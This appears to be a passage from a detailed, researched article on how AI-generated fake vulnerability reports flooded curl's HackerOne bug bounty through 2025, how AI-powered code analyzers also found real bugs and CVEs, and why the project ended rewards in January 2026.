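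In *Curl vs AI*, an Open Source Security podcast episode from that month, Stenberg and the host compared AI with fuzzing, which tests programs by feeding them masses of random input. Fuzzing worked poorly at first but later became one of the best ways to find security flaws. Stenberg replied "Absolutely!" when someone on Mastodon asked whether another project could reuse the guidelines.

### HackerOne's answer

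Stenberg had asked HackerOne that week for "something stronger", including better tools for stopping such reports. Alex Rice, a co-founder in charge of the company's technology and security, told Purdy in a statement that HackerOne treated reports with "hallucinated vulnerabilities" or vague technical content as spam and could take action against the people who sent them. He added that report quality was rising overall because AI helped researchers express themselves clearly, especially when English was their second language.

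Rice repeated this to The New Stack on 16 May and added that HackerOne had not found "widespread evidence of AI-generated hallucinations". He gave no figures. He and Stenberg could both have been right, because the average quality of reports across all of HackerOne's customers can improve while reports to one famous open-source project get worse. But clear writing made slop hard for curl to recognize, and if HackerOne judged quality partly by how well a report read, some invented reports would have raised its average.

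The company and curl now had almost the same rule. Both allowed AI and punished reporters for making things up, but they differed over enforcement. Joe Cooper, commenting on Mastodon, was more concerned that HackerOne hadn't banned evilginx "after the first obviously bullshit report". A project can block a reporter only from its own inbox, so only the platform can stop that person from sending similar reports to other projects.

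Ten weeks later another HackerOne co-founder, Michiel Prins, sounded less relaxed. In *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025), he reported "a rise in false positives" generated by language models. The company had just launched a service that uses AI to sort incoming reports before human analysts check them. Bugcrowd had seen no significant spike in slop, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was still rejecting less than 10% of its monthly reports. But a developer of the open-source project CycloneDX had shut down its bounty after getting "almost entirely AI slop reports".

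In May, people were already discussing the use of AI to filter reports. Jim Clover, who runs an IT company, gave the HTTP/3 report to a ChatGPT model, which correctly flagged the report for citing functions that don't exist. This was one success on a report already known to be false, so it doesn't show how often the model would have dismissed a real vulnerability, which would be the worse mistake for curl. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation had opposed such filters in March, arguing that they would only increase the use of generative AI.

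Stenberg was more open to a refundable deposit for each report, which he thought HackerOne might introduce. He was not yet willing to give up the bounty. When a security tester suggested replacing it with full-time staff, he cited the bounty's totals, which work out at about 1,100 USD per confirmed vulnerability, and wrote that no professional "would come even close to that cost/performance ratio". He added that he would have liked to hire more people but struggled to get companies to support the project.

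## July 2025: "Death by a thousand slops" and the week of eight reports

In *Death by a thousand slops*, published on Monday 14 July 2025, Stenberg asked whether curl should stop paying for vulnerability reports. In May he had defended the bounty as better value than any professional. He now wrote that AI slop made up about 20% of the year's submissions, "way more" than ever before. By early July only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. curl was receiving about two reports a week. The bounty had brought in 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for more than 90,000 USD, and he wrote that he had "previously" considered it a success.

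Human slop, the kind he could not pin on an AI, was growing too and had the same effect on the team.

### The count of 1 August

After a few weeks' vacation, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2025*, broke down the 69 reports of the year so far. Subtracting his figures of 9 May gives the reports that arrived in between:

| | 1 January to 9 May | 10 May to 1 August | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
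| Reports | 32 | 37 | 69 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 2 | 3 | 5 (7.2%) |
| Ordinary bugs | 10 | 8 | 18 (26.1%) |
| Marked AI slop | 6 | 9 | 15 (21.7%) |
| Other reports closed as not applicable | 14 | 17 | 31 (44.9%) |

The confirmed rate is higher than the 5% in his post, but there were so few reports that one or two confirmations account for the difference. Three confirmed reports out of 60 would be 5%.

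Curl received 37 reports in the last twelve weeks, or about three a week, compared with fewer than two a week before 9 May. Reports marked as AI slop came more than twice as often as before.

The share of worthless reports had hardly changed, however. The team rejected 46 of the 69 reports (66.7%) as neither a vulnerability nor a bug, compared with 66.0% in the years before January 2024. Among the rest, vulnerabilities fell from 15.4% to 7.2% of all reports, while ordinary bugs rose from 18.6% to 26.1%. Slop can't explain the falling confirmation rate if the share of worthless reports stayed the same. Stenberg later suggested another possible reason: researchers had found the "low hanging fruit" in the bounty's first five years.

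The team still had more worthless reports to read, because the total number of reports was growing. The worthless ones came in at about 1.1 a week between 2019 and January 2024, and at about 2.2 a week between 10 May and 1 August 2025.

Stenberg's July post did not mention reports of ordinary bugs, and some readers overlooked them. Two readers commenting on Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025) subtracted the 20% and the 5% from 100 and concluded that the remaining 75% were false reports written without AI. About a quarter of all reports described real bugs, so the worthless reports that Stenberg had not marked as AI slop came to about 45%. He did not believe that people had written all of those without AI.

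### What eight reports cost

Stenberg encourages the other members of the seven-person security team to comment on each report "to back me up", so that the team judges it correctly. Each report therefore occupies three or four people. He estimated that each of them spends perhaps 30 minutes on it, and sometimes as much as three hours. By that estimate, one report takes between 1.5 and 12 person-hours, and eight would take between 12 and 96.

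His wording suggests that most reports fall near the lower end. The total would reach 96 hours only if four people spent three hours on each of the eight reports.

Losing the same number of hours affected some members far more than others. Stenberg could waste three hours and still have time left, but he guessed that the six part-timers had only three hours a week each, or 18 in total. If he worked on every report with two or three of them, and each person spent an hour, eight reports would take 16 to 24 hours of the part-timers' time, which is roughly all of it. Two reports, the number in an average week, would take four to six hours.

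One Slashdot reader mocked "the overwhelming crush of two bug reports a week" for such a critical piece of software. The reader has a point about an average week. By Stenberg's estimate, the 46 worthless reports up to 1 August took the whole team between 69 and 552 person-hours, or about 2 to 18 a week. The range is wide because he guessed how long the reports took instead of recording it. The estimate also leaves out the interruptions to other work and what he called the "emotional toll" of dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities".

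The time spent on each report depends partly on how the team chooses to work. If one person looked at each report first and called in the others only when it seemed plausible, a bad report might take half an hour in total. But that person would be the only safeguard against rejecting a real vulnerability in code that runs on billions of devices.

### "Times eight"

After describing these hours and the toll, Stenberg added on a separate line, "Times *eight* the last week alone" (italics in the original). This most naturally means that the team had gone through all this eight times in a week, once for each report. The weekly average was two, so this was about four times the usual number.

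Others have retold the week of eight reports as a much larger surge. AMR, the hacker writing for Bugcrowd, says submissions reached "eight times the normal rate" by July 2025. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes spikes of eight times the average of two reports a week, which would be sixteen in one week.

Stenberg's own emails make sixteen very unlikely. Late on Friday 11 July, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] July 11, 2025*, wrote that curl had received "no less than six" security reports that week. Sixteen would require ten more before he published the post at 12:38 on Monday, while eight would require only two. At least one more probably did arrive, because his public list of slop grew from 20 entries on Friday to 21 on Monday, and the new entry has a higher HackerOne number than any report he linked to in the email.

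HackerOne's dates are available for two of the six reports, both from the early hours of Wednesday 9 July, about two and a half hours apart. brobagazzzx (2025) reported a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The supposed flaw was in a function that curl's encryption library calls to log keys. This was the only one of the six reports that the team marked as AI slop. mrtufan (2025) reported that curl can read files on the user's own disk if given an address that starts with file://. Such addresses exist for that purpose, and Stenberg thought this report had probably raised the most eyebrows.

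The team closed all six as not applicable, but one led to some work on curl. Its sender insisted that curl was insecure because it allowed version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Stenberg did not agree that this made curl insecure, but he thought it might be time to require at least version 1.2 by default, and he began writing the change that week.

### Twenty-one reports in public

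Stenberg ended the July post with a copy of his slop list, for readers "still innocently unaware" of what AI slop looks like. Eleven of the 21 titles refer to memory errors: six buffer overflows, two uses after free, two memory leaks (failing to release memory), and one double free (releasing the same block twice). These are textbook errors in C, the language curl is written in, so a chatbot asked for a flaw in a C program can name one without having looked at the code.

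Other reports on the list describe curl doing what its user told it to do. In the latest of the 21, according to Vulners, a database of security reports, the reporter complained that curl does not reject requests containing two headers that each tell a server where the request ends. If two servers in a chain follow different headers, an attacker may be able to smuggle a second request past the first server. But curl is the program sending the request, and anyone who wants to send a misleading one can do so with any tool. Another report concerns an option that lets a program replace the standard command in a web request, which the reporter called a way around proxies. A different report describes an overflow in a small server that the project uses only for testing curl.

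Several titles imitate professional work. Two include a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of types of software flaw. Two others refer to earlier curl reports or vulnerabilities, as the Bard report did in October 2023. In the interview *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg picked out made-up function names, false alarms about common C functions such as strcpy, and length.

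The entry *("possible") UAF*, from early 2025 judging by its number, claims another use-after-free and includes output from Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for memory errors. The output has rows of x's in place of memory addresses, so either the reporter blanked them out or nobody had run the tool. The reporter admits to being a beginner, asks to be corrected on any misunderstanding, and states that the report "has been assisted by AI". This disclosure followed curl's rule about AI use, but the report still ended up on the list.

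The list probably understates the problem. It covers only reports sent to the bounty on HackerOne, and Stenberg notes there that several others are highly suspicious. Deciding what counts as AI slop also takes judgment. Stenberg did not mark mrtufan's complaint about file:// addresses as AI slop in July, but a report with nearly the same title and the same supposed flaw later appeared on the list, perhaps because its text was more obviously written by a chatbot.

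curl had started publishing the worst reports fairly recently. In 2022 Stenberg wrote that the project made reports public unless they were rubbish. By September 2025, he wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, it was disclosing all reports once they were closed, for the sake of openness. Anyone can click through from the list to the whole conversation and the reporter's username. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a more explicit warning from January 2026, in which the project said it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting the team's time.

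Shaming does not seem to have slowed the reports. Of the 21 entries that followed the HTTP/3 report, six came in the ten weeks before the July post and 15 in the 19 weeks after it. The pace therefore rose a little, though curl was receiving more reports of every kind by then. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, wrote that he was still adding to the list and banning people. Twice that week, a reporter had claimed a flaw in curl and supplied demonstration code that did not use curl.

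The list contains repeats. Its second and 29th entries both report a buffer overflow in the opening of a WebSocket connection. Whoever submitted the later report could have looked through the list first and found the earlier conversation, in which Stenberg had shown that no such overflow existed.

Shaming would probably have little effect. Reporters use invented names that they can drop, so they have little to lose. People who honestly believe a chatbot's answer don't expect ridicule, so the threat can't deter them until they have been ridiculed once. The list was more useful as evidence, because journalists, other maintainers and HackerOne could read the reports and see what Stenberg was complaining about.

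### Better tools and reputation

Stenberg wanted HackerOne to help, though he said he didn't know exactly how. He asked for "more tools and knobs to tweak", "if we are to keep the program with them", and wrote that he had contacted the company again.

By early 2026, Stenberg's list of what curl needs from any reporting system included labels for slop, a way to block abusive users, and extra conditions for submitting, such as a limit on the number of reports or a minimum account age. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that projects could do something about AI-generated reports without ending their bounties. He conceded that this would be harder for open-source projects, because they have few resources and want to stay open to everyone.

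A minimum account age would make it harder for reporters to escape a ban or a low reputation score by opening a new account. It would not help with the number of reporters. It seemed to Stenberg that if one went away, a thousand more would remain.

A reputation filter would not have kept out the two reporters who had annoyed Stenberg most publicly, though. The sender of the WebSocket report had a decent reputation on HackerOne, and evilginx had apparently earned rewards from well-known companies. The filter would also have shut out a newcomer who had found a real vulnerability.

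A score that followed reporters across platforms might work better. One Slashdot reader proposed linking a person's record on GitHub, bug trackers and other sites to a single identity. Another replied that people could buy a good reputation or organize attacks on somebody else's. Stenberg also came to suspect that curl would eventually need shared information about how reporters had behaved toward other projects.

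### The argument over a fee

Readers kept suggesting that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was good. Stenberg agreed in July that this would probably slow the reports significantly, but he thought it "rather hostile" for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for it, and he added that "managing money is painful".

In January 2026 he gave his reasons more fully. Charging people in many countries is complicated, and refunds, disputed card payments and complaints would create more work for a team trying to reduce it. A fee would also deter some people from reporting, including some who had found real vulnerabilities. He thought dropping the reward was better, but did not rule out a fee later.

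The best opposing case came from a Slashdot reader who suggested a 50 USD deposit. curl would refund it for any real bug, and also for a mistaken report if the mistake was not obvious and a person had clearly spent a lot of time on it in good faith. The reader argued that anyone who has found a real flaw in curl will have no trouble raising 50 USD. Other readers proposed 20 USD or thought one dollar would be enough. One compared bad reports to phone scams, which the reader said took off when calls became almost free.

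The right amount depends on what the deposit is for. If the aim is to pay for wasted time, even 50 USD is modest. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, that is about 4 to 33 USD an hour.

The deposit needed to deter gamblers depends on the reward. Suppose that curl pays roughly 500 USD, its bounty for a low-severity flaw, and refunds a 50 USD deposit only for confirmed vulnerabilities. A gambler with probability *p* of success breaks even when 500*p* = 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* is about 9%. That is slightly more than the 7.2% of reports that curl had confirmed by 1 August, so submitting an average report would lose money. With a one-dollar deposit, the break-even probability falls to about 0.2%, and almost any plausible guess is worth submitting. Refunding deposits for ordinary bugs and honest mistakes would make gambling more attractive, as would the larger rewards for more severe flaws.

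This reasoning applies to people who know their report may be wrong. People whom a chatbot has convinced that a bug is real expect to get the deposit back, so they would pay it the first time. Having to enter a card number might make some of them check the claim again, but the deposit would mainly prevent second attempts. It would also create a new kind of dispute, because curl's team would have to decide who had acted in good faith and would keep the money whenever it decided against the reporter.

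In the comments on Slashdot's *cURL Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), a reader imagined a startup that would run the bug tracker, charge reporters by credit card and pay the bounties out of the fees, at no cost to the project. In 2025, curl received about nine worthless reports for every confirmed vulnerability. At that rate, forfeited deposits of 50 USD would bring in about 460 USD for each confirmed vulnerability, close to a low-severity reward. But if the deposit deterred people from sending bad reports, there would be no money for the bounties.

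AMR expects deposits and stricter checks on new accounts to spread through the industry. Neither resolves Stenberg's objection that some people who find real flaws would not or could not pay.

### Dropping the reward

Ending the payments would also leave people no reason to gamble on a reward, and it required no new system. Stenberg expected it to make curl much less interesting to "the general populace", whom he pictured asking an AI random questions in "desperate attempts" to earn something.

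Stenberg thought ending the bounty would make curl less appealing to professional, highly skilled researchers, and he wondered whether the project had to accept that loss. The risk was bigger than the number of reporters suggests, because five people had received more than two thirds of the money by October 2024. The bounty's value depended heavily on whether a few people like Harry Sintonen would keep examining curl without pay.

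Stenberg was also not certain that removing the reward money would completely stop the flood, and he thought the team should prepare for it to continue. Many reporters seemed to "genuinely think they help out", he wrote, because the marketing of AI companies had fooled them. Unlike people who wanted to be paid, these reporters would have no reason to stop when the money did.

The bounty would continue as before while the team used the rest of 2025 to think about what to do. On 1 August Stenberg wrote that they had still not decided, but would consider dropping the bounty completely "later this year" unless the rate of slop went down.

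On 16 August, Stenberg gave a keynote on the subject in Bonn at FrOSCon, a German open-source conference. He had been the first speaker announced for its 20th edition, according to FrOSCon's *Keynote Announcement* (2025). Stenberg's *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (2025) reports that all of the room's few hundred seats were taken, and that people filled the stairs and stood along the walls. The program entry, FrOSCon's *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (2025), said the talk would show how such reports create "a DDoS on projects". It described users who ask an AI for help with everything and pass on an answer that "sounds right", but it did not mention money.

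## Late 2025: AI-assisted findings that were real

On 11 August 2025, curl received what Stenberg considers its first accurate security report made with AI. In May, he had written that curl had never seen a valid security report made with AI help. The August report came from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for unknown vulnerabilities, and curl later published the flaw as CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that he could not tell how much of the work the agent had done, because the exchange "felt very human".

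In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher based in Poland and a stranger to the curl team, reported a memory error in the code that let curl log in to FTP servers using Kerberos, an authentication system. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, wrote that the team had more or less confirmed the vulnerability when it noticed that another bug stopped the whole feature from working. Attackers could not reach the flaw, so the team did not publish a CVE. It removed the feature instead, along with almost 1,000 lines of code.

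### From a product trial to a list of 200

Rogers and a colleague had been looking for a tool to help with code reviews at work. They wanted an AI-powered analyzer, which uses a language model to search source code for defects. Google turned up little except blog posts and academic papers, but Rogers eventually found some products through Reddit. His *Hacking with AI SASTs* compares five of them: Almanax, Corgea, ZeroPath, Gecko and Amplify. (SAST stands for static application security testing, the search for flaws in source code without running it.) Rogers tried the products first on code with known flaws and then on open-source projects, including curl.

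He first ran two full scans of the same code, because the tools give different results each time. He then scanned again, using a written rule to instruct the tool to report all serious bugs, even those that were not vulnerabilities, and to work out what the programmer had intended and report any code that did something else. When he didn't understand a finding, he gave ChatGPT the description and the source code and asked whether the bug was real. He also had ChatGPT list search commands to find other relevant code and write scripts to trigger the bug.

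At first Rogers checked the findings himself and sent curl fixes. The analyzers proposed patches, but he told Bressers (2025), who hosts the Open Source Security podcast, that he didn't think he had forwarded any of them word for word. After about 15 reports, Stenberg emailed to ask where they were coming from. The reports concerned unrelated parts of curl, some of which Stenberg had not touched in years. Rogers explained, and Stenberg asked for all the results so he could check them himself.

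Rogers sent five files containing more than 200 possible defects. On Mastodon, Stenberg called them "actually truly awesome findings" and wrote that he had already merged 22 fixes and had more than twice as many issues left to read. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, later found 49 completed pull requests, or proposed changes, crediting Rogers's data in curl's public code repository. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 26, 2025*, also counted 49 fixes, more than a third of the 133 bug fixes curl had merged in the 16 days since its last release.

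Hardly any of these were security fixes. Stenberg thought the list might contain one or two real vulnerabilities, but described most of the findings as tiny mistakes. Rogers told Bressers that none of the curl findings were critical and that most were in old code. The Kerberos flaw was the closest Rogers came to a published vulnerability that September.

### More misses than the bounty

Rogers soon sent a second list of 47 issues and a third of 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI-powered analyzer, sent about twenty more. In total, the team read 809 issues from ZeroPath and Aisle and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The first list had produced about 50 fixes from some 200 issues, so the rate for the rest was only about 12%. Stenberg believed that the easy fixes were mostly done.

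A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Slop?* (2025) asked how many wrong reports had to be filtered out to find the 50 bugs, and thought the method was a failure if the answer was more than 50. By that standard, both the AI-assisted lists and curl's bug bounty failed, though a larger share of the bounty's reports were right. By 1 August, about a third of the reports curl had received through HackerOne that year described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Stenberg was nevertheless delighted with the lists and was thinking of closing the bounty.

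Rejecting an issue on the lists took much less effort than rejecting a HackerOne report. A typical entry named a file and line numbers, quoted the code and gave a reason in a few sentences, so a maintainer could open the file and decide. Stenberg and Stefan Eissing got through the first 200 or so in about a week, whereas eight HackerOne reports in July may have used up nearly all the time the part-time maintainers had. Nobody was waiting for an answer to each entry or arguing that it was critical.

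Most of the rejected entries were not false positives either. Rogers writes in *Retrospective* that Stenberg put ZeroPath's false positives at around 20%. If that rate held for all 809 issues, about two thirds were not false positives but still went unfixed. Stenberg describes such issues as too minor to bother with, or as points on which the team didn't quite agree with the tool. He found that even these often contained some insight.

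The lists were still a lot of work. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 3, 2025*, recalled that curl had dropped older analyzers because it could not make them stop repeating findings it had already rejected, and he wondered whether the new ones would be any better. By the end of October the team was "somewhat struggling" with the volume of findings from ZeroPath. It passed several of the descriptions to another group, Artiphishell, whose AI tools triggered two of the reported problems, one of which turned out to be intended behavior.

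### What the older tools had missed

curl's developers already used strict compiler warnings, five other code analysis tools and a fuzzing service, and they fixed everything these reported. Any new kind of tool would probably have found something they had missed. Stenberg makes a similar point when he places AI-powered analyzers fourth in a series, after better compilers, conventional analyzers and fuzzing, each of which exposed mistakes that nobody had seen before. He called the new tools an evolution, not a revolution, because curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release anyway.

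The new AI-powered analyzers read source files directly, including code that only an unusual build would contain. Conventional analyzers need a build, a version of the program assembled for a particular system and set of libraries, and curl can be built in too many combinations to analyze them all. Stenberg thought this advantage was a main reason the new tools produced so many findings.

The AI tools could also draw on some knowledge of what the code was supposed to do. One bug concerned SMTP, the protocol for sending email. An SMTP connection can start unencrypted, with the server listing the features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the two sides can switch to encryption. The SMTP specification requires programs to accept such words in any mix of upper and lower case, but curl compared them case-sensitively. If a server offered "starttls", curl did not recognize the offer and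 could carry on without encryption. There is nothing in this code for a conventional analyzer to flag, since it is valid C and compares two words correctly. The mistake appears only when someone compares the code with the specification. Rogers's scans found the same mistake in curl's code for IMAP, a protocol for reading email.

The tools also compared the code with its comments. According to one comment, the next line removed a login method from the list of supported methods. The line actually flipped the method's entry, so it would add the method if it wasn't already on the list. In another case the code was correct, but a comment wrongly described a value as optional when leaving it out would have crashed the program. Stenberg warned that an outdated comment can also cause the tool to report a bug that isn't there.

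Other findings were edge cases that curl's tests did not cover. With one encryption library, curl failed if the size of a certain file was a multiple of 256 bytes. The Kerberos login code had contained a memory leak for more than ten years. The leak occurred only if a server sent a message of the wrong length, which made the function stop before it released the memory.

The tools could also examine the libraries that curl calls. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience the tools can point out wrong assumptions about the data a library returns, whereas a normal analyzer looks only at curl's own code.

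Rogers compares conventional analyzers to spell-checkers, which look for mistakes from a fixed list, and the new tools to grammar checkers, which use context. In his tests, however, ZeroPath often misread macros, the abbreviations that C programmers define for pieces of code. The severity ratings seemed almost random to him. None of the new tools found an endless loop he already knew about in a popular image-processing package, even after he wrote a rule describing that kind of bug.

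### The CVEs

On 23 September, while the team was still working through Rogers's first list, Fort reported a real vulnerability that he had found with Aisle's analyzer. By mid-December curl had three more waiting for publication, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, wrote that AI-powered tools had found all three. He didn't name them, but the reporting dates in curl's advisories point to the last three in this table:

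| CVE | Reported | Reporter | Flaw | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10966 | 23 September | Stanislav Fort, Aisle | curl did not verify the identity of an SFTP file server | 505 USD |
| CVE-2025-13034 | 9 November | Stanislav Fort, Aisle | curl could skip a check for impostors on HTTP/3 connections | 2,540 USD |
| CVE-2025-14017 | 1 December | Stanislav Fort, Aisle | Encryption settings could fail when a program ran several LDAP directory connections at once | 2,540 USD |
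| CVE-2025-14524 | 9 December | anonymous237 | A redirect could pass a login token to the wrong server | 505 USD |

The three flaws Fort reported fit Stenberg's explanation about builds. The first affects only copies of curl that use one particular SSH library, according to curl's *CVE-2025-10966* (2025). The second occurs only with a certain pair of libraries and when the user has switched off the standard certificate check. For the third, Stenberg (2026), in *[ADVISORY] curl CVE-2025-14017*, recommends building curl with a different LDAP library. Few people would have run a conventional analyzer on any of these combinations.

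None of these four bugs involves a memory error, unlike most of the slop reports on Stenberg's July list. curl's advisories for three of them, including *CVE-2025-13034* (2026) and *CVE-2025-14524* (2026), state that the bug is "not considered a C mistake".

Slop kept arriving alongside these reports. In the last week of October, curl received six reports through HackerOne. It marked three as AI slop and closed the other three as not applicable. Stenberg found it "ironic" that AI could be so accurate and so useless at the same time. In the December week when the login-token report arrived, two of the six submissions were slop.

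At FOSDEM on 1 February 2026, he said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. According to his October figures, curl had already passed 100 within a month of Rogers's first list, so this total is weak evidence of how many the tools found afterwards. His opinion of AI for reviewing new code had changed more noticeably. In October he had found GitHub's Copilot "mostly underwhelming" as a reviewer, but by December he was asking it and a second tool to review his own changes and called the reviews "pretty helpful".

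### The tool or its user?

The Register's article on Rogers's findings, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Slop?*, concluded that "the problem is people rather than technology". Stenberg largely agreed. He had written that the findings showed what AI could do "in the hands of the correct people", and one of his slides at the talk Brockmeier covered read "Not really about AI, but the abuse". In January 2024, he had similarly predicted that even a small human check would greatly improve the results.

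Rogers's use of ChatGPT supports this view. Unlike the senders of slop, he gave the chatbot a specific claim and the relevant code, asked whether the claim was true, and could judge the reply. He could also recognize absurd findings. When a tool flagged Squid, a proxy server, for letting people reach other sites through it, he rejected the finding because proxies are meant to do that.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had run a contest in which AI tools searched curl and other programs for flaws without human help. By December the curl team had checked the results and found no real flaws. This is only weak evidence that the tools need human help, because the contest was about finding flaws that the organizers had planted.

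But Rogers's comparison of products is harder to reconcile with the idea that the technology was not at fault. Rogers, a competent user, tried all five himself. ZeroPath found practically all the known flaws and, by his estimate, about 98% of the bugs that curl later fixed. Gecko and Amplify found almost nothing, and nearly everything Amplify reported was false. Rogers also told Bressers that pasting the tools' findings unchecked would have worked perhaps half the time, depending on the tool. He was talking about bugs in general, not vulnerabilities, but a careless person would still have sent curl far better reports with ZeroPath than with a chatbot.

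Checking before sending does not fully separate the two groups either. Rogers checked his early reports, but the lists that led to most of the fixes went to curl largely unchecked. Bressers assumed that a raw list would have put Rogers on Stenberg's list of slop. It didn't, because Stenberg, the person best able to judge the entries, had asked for them, and Rogers had described them as possible defects found by a tool. Someone who sends a chatbot's guess as a critical vulnerability gives the maintainers the same checking to do, but without their consent and with an obligation to treat it as urgent.

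Rogers's lists also reached curl outside HackerOne, so each item did not trigger the full security procedure. This reduced the work, but the channel did not determine the quality of the reports. Fort's September report and the login-token report both came through HackerOne, the second from an anonymous account much like those that sent slop. If curl had turned away unknown reporters that autumn, it might have missed a real vulnerability.

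Other projects might not be able to accept such lists. Bressers worried about what sixty good bug reports would do to someone who has an hour a week for their project. A few years earlier, Rogers had reported about 50 flaws to Squid's developers, found largely by reading the code. They were grateful but had no time to fix them, and working through the list together took two and a half years. He suggested that the companies give projects free access to their analyzers so that maintainers could run the scans themselves. curl got access to ZeroPath in October.

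Stenberg's explanation accounts well for why people sent curl claims they had not checked, but less well for how many of those claims were false, because that depended heavily on the tool. In 2026, after good reports made with AI had replaced the slop, he said on LinkedIn that the change was "primarily because the tooling has improved", according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

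## December 2025 to January 2026: the decision to end the bounty

In July 2025 Stenberg and his colleagues had more or less agreed to wait a few months before changing the bounty. Patrick Monnerat had suggested on a curl mailing list that the project leave HackerOne, because the platform advertised curl's rewards too much. In *Re: rethink the bug-bounty?*, Stenberg (2025) replied that without a bounty there would be no point in staying on HackerOne. By August he had asked the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that paid the rewards, whether curl could leave the platform and keep the money. The fund had not yet replied when he told the list about the request in *A future off HackerOne?* (Stenberg, 2025).

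### Thirty-one reports in four weeks

Stenberg kept a running count of new HackerOne reports in *Daniel's week*, the email he sends to his mailing list. On 6 December 2025 he counted four, none of which described even an ordinary bug. On 13 December he counted six more, one of which was real. Twelve more came in the following week, and the team confirmed none of them. On 20 December he wrote that he felt he had done nothing but handle security reports. He hoped for a slower Christmas week.

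The team received nine reports that week and confirmed one. In the *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that reporters now almost always used AI, which nearly always made their reports much longer than necessary. He complained of "So. Much. Wasted. Time." The week's longest report ran to 736 lines, and he thought 20 would have been enough.

Two of the 31 reports described real vulnerabilities. Some of the good reports that month came by email instead of through HackerOne, so HackerOne's confirmed rate slightly understates the quality of the reports curl received.

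Stenberg (2025) posted a chart of reports per year on Mastodon that month with the comment "This is not working." He wrote that the number of reports was "going through the roof, while the quality is going through the floor". In the *Daniel's week* of 2 January 2026, he called the holidays possibly the most intense period of the year and promised an announcement about the flood of reports later that month.

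The same email gives the full-year totals: 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024. Together with his earlier counts, they show how late in the year most of the increase came:

| Period | Reports | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 1.6 |
| 1 January to 9 May 2025 | 32 | 1.7 |
| 10 May to 1 August 2025 | 37 | 3.1 |
| 2 August to 31 December 2025 | 112 | 5.2 |
| 1 to 16 January 2026 | 20 | 8.8 |

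When Stenberg complained in May that the reports amounted to a denial of service, curl was receiving hardly more of them than the year before. By December it was normally receiving eight a week, a number he had treated as exceptional in July. By his July estimate, that load could take up nearly all the time the security team's six part-time members had for curl.

The reports took up the security team's time and tried its patience, but they did not visibly slow curl's development in 2025. In *A curl 2025 review*, Stenberg (2025) counted more than 3,400 commits, or recorded changes to the code, which was 40% more than in any previous year. They came from more than 150 people.

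### A proposal that became news

The second full week of January began with seven HackerOne reports within sixteen hours. Some described "true and proper bugs", but none identified a vulnerability, and the team needed a good while to deal with them all. The *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026 puts the total for the year to that point at twenty reports. AMR, writing for Bugcrowd, later stated that none of the twenty identified a vulnerability, but Stenberg had said that only about the seven.

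On 14 January, Stenberg opened a pull request that removed the bounty from curl's documentation. The seven reports can't have been the main cause, since he had been planning some kind of announcement since at least 2 January.

curl's pull requests are public, and reporters soon found this one. Stenberg told heise online that it was "technically" still a proposal, but that it was going to happen. When he published his own explanation on 26 January, he could already list eleven articles about it. He was not used to this, and in the *Daniel's week* of 23 January 2026 he called it "quite ineffective", because people kept asking him questions that he was about to answer in his post. Eight of the eleven headlines mention AI. His post also gave two other reasons, but most of the coverage appeared before he published it.

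The pull request gave one reason, which was that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to find and make up problems in bad faith. The draft, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), said "We have concluded the hard way" that this was so. The version that shipped with curl 8.19.0 omits "the hard way" but keeps the claim about the incentive.

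### The new terms

At the end of January, curl stopped offering rewards for vulnerabilities of any severity. It also stopped helping researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else, which mattered because an outside fund had provided the money for more than four years.

Stenberg asked people to report suspected flaws through GitHub's private reporting feature or by email instead of through HackerOne. He thanked HackerOne for hosting the program for free, but thought that leaving would make the end of the bounty more obvious. Leaving also made the result harder to interpret, because a drop in bad reports in February could be due either to the end of rewards or to the move away from a platform where people look for programs that pay. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

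The last of the terms was a promise to keep banning and publicly ridiculing everyone who sent AI slop. Stenberg had just spent part of a week arguing about this with someone he had ridiculed, who said he had "ruined their professional life". He found that exaggerated, because he had published only an alias used for a single report and didn't know the person's name or even which continent they lived on. But the conversation reminded him that such people are often "just ordinary mislead humans" who might learn from the experience, and that this one could be a teenager who had made one mistake.

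Stenberg decided to keep shaming people who sent bad reports, but with more restraint. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) presents shaming as apparently the only option he had left. Stenberg himself called it only "one of the better ways" to teach people not to report a flaw they don't understand and can't reproduce. Moving to GitHub would make this harder, because HackerOne let the team easily publish closed reports. He still had to work out a replacement for that.

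### How much of the decline was slop?

In the announcement, Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who seemed to want to "poke holes rather than to help". As evidence of the damage, he cited a drop in the share of reports that were confirmed, from above 15% to below 5%.

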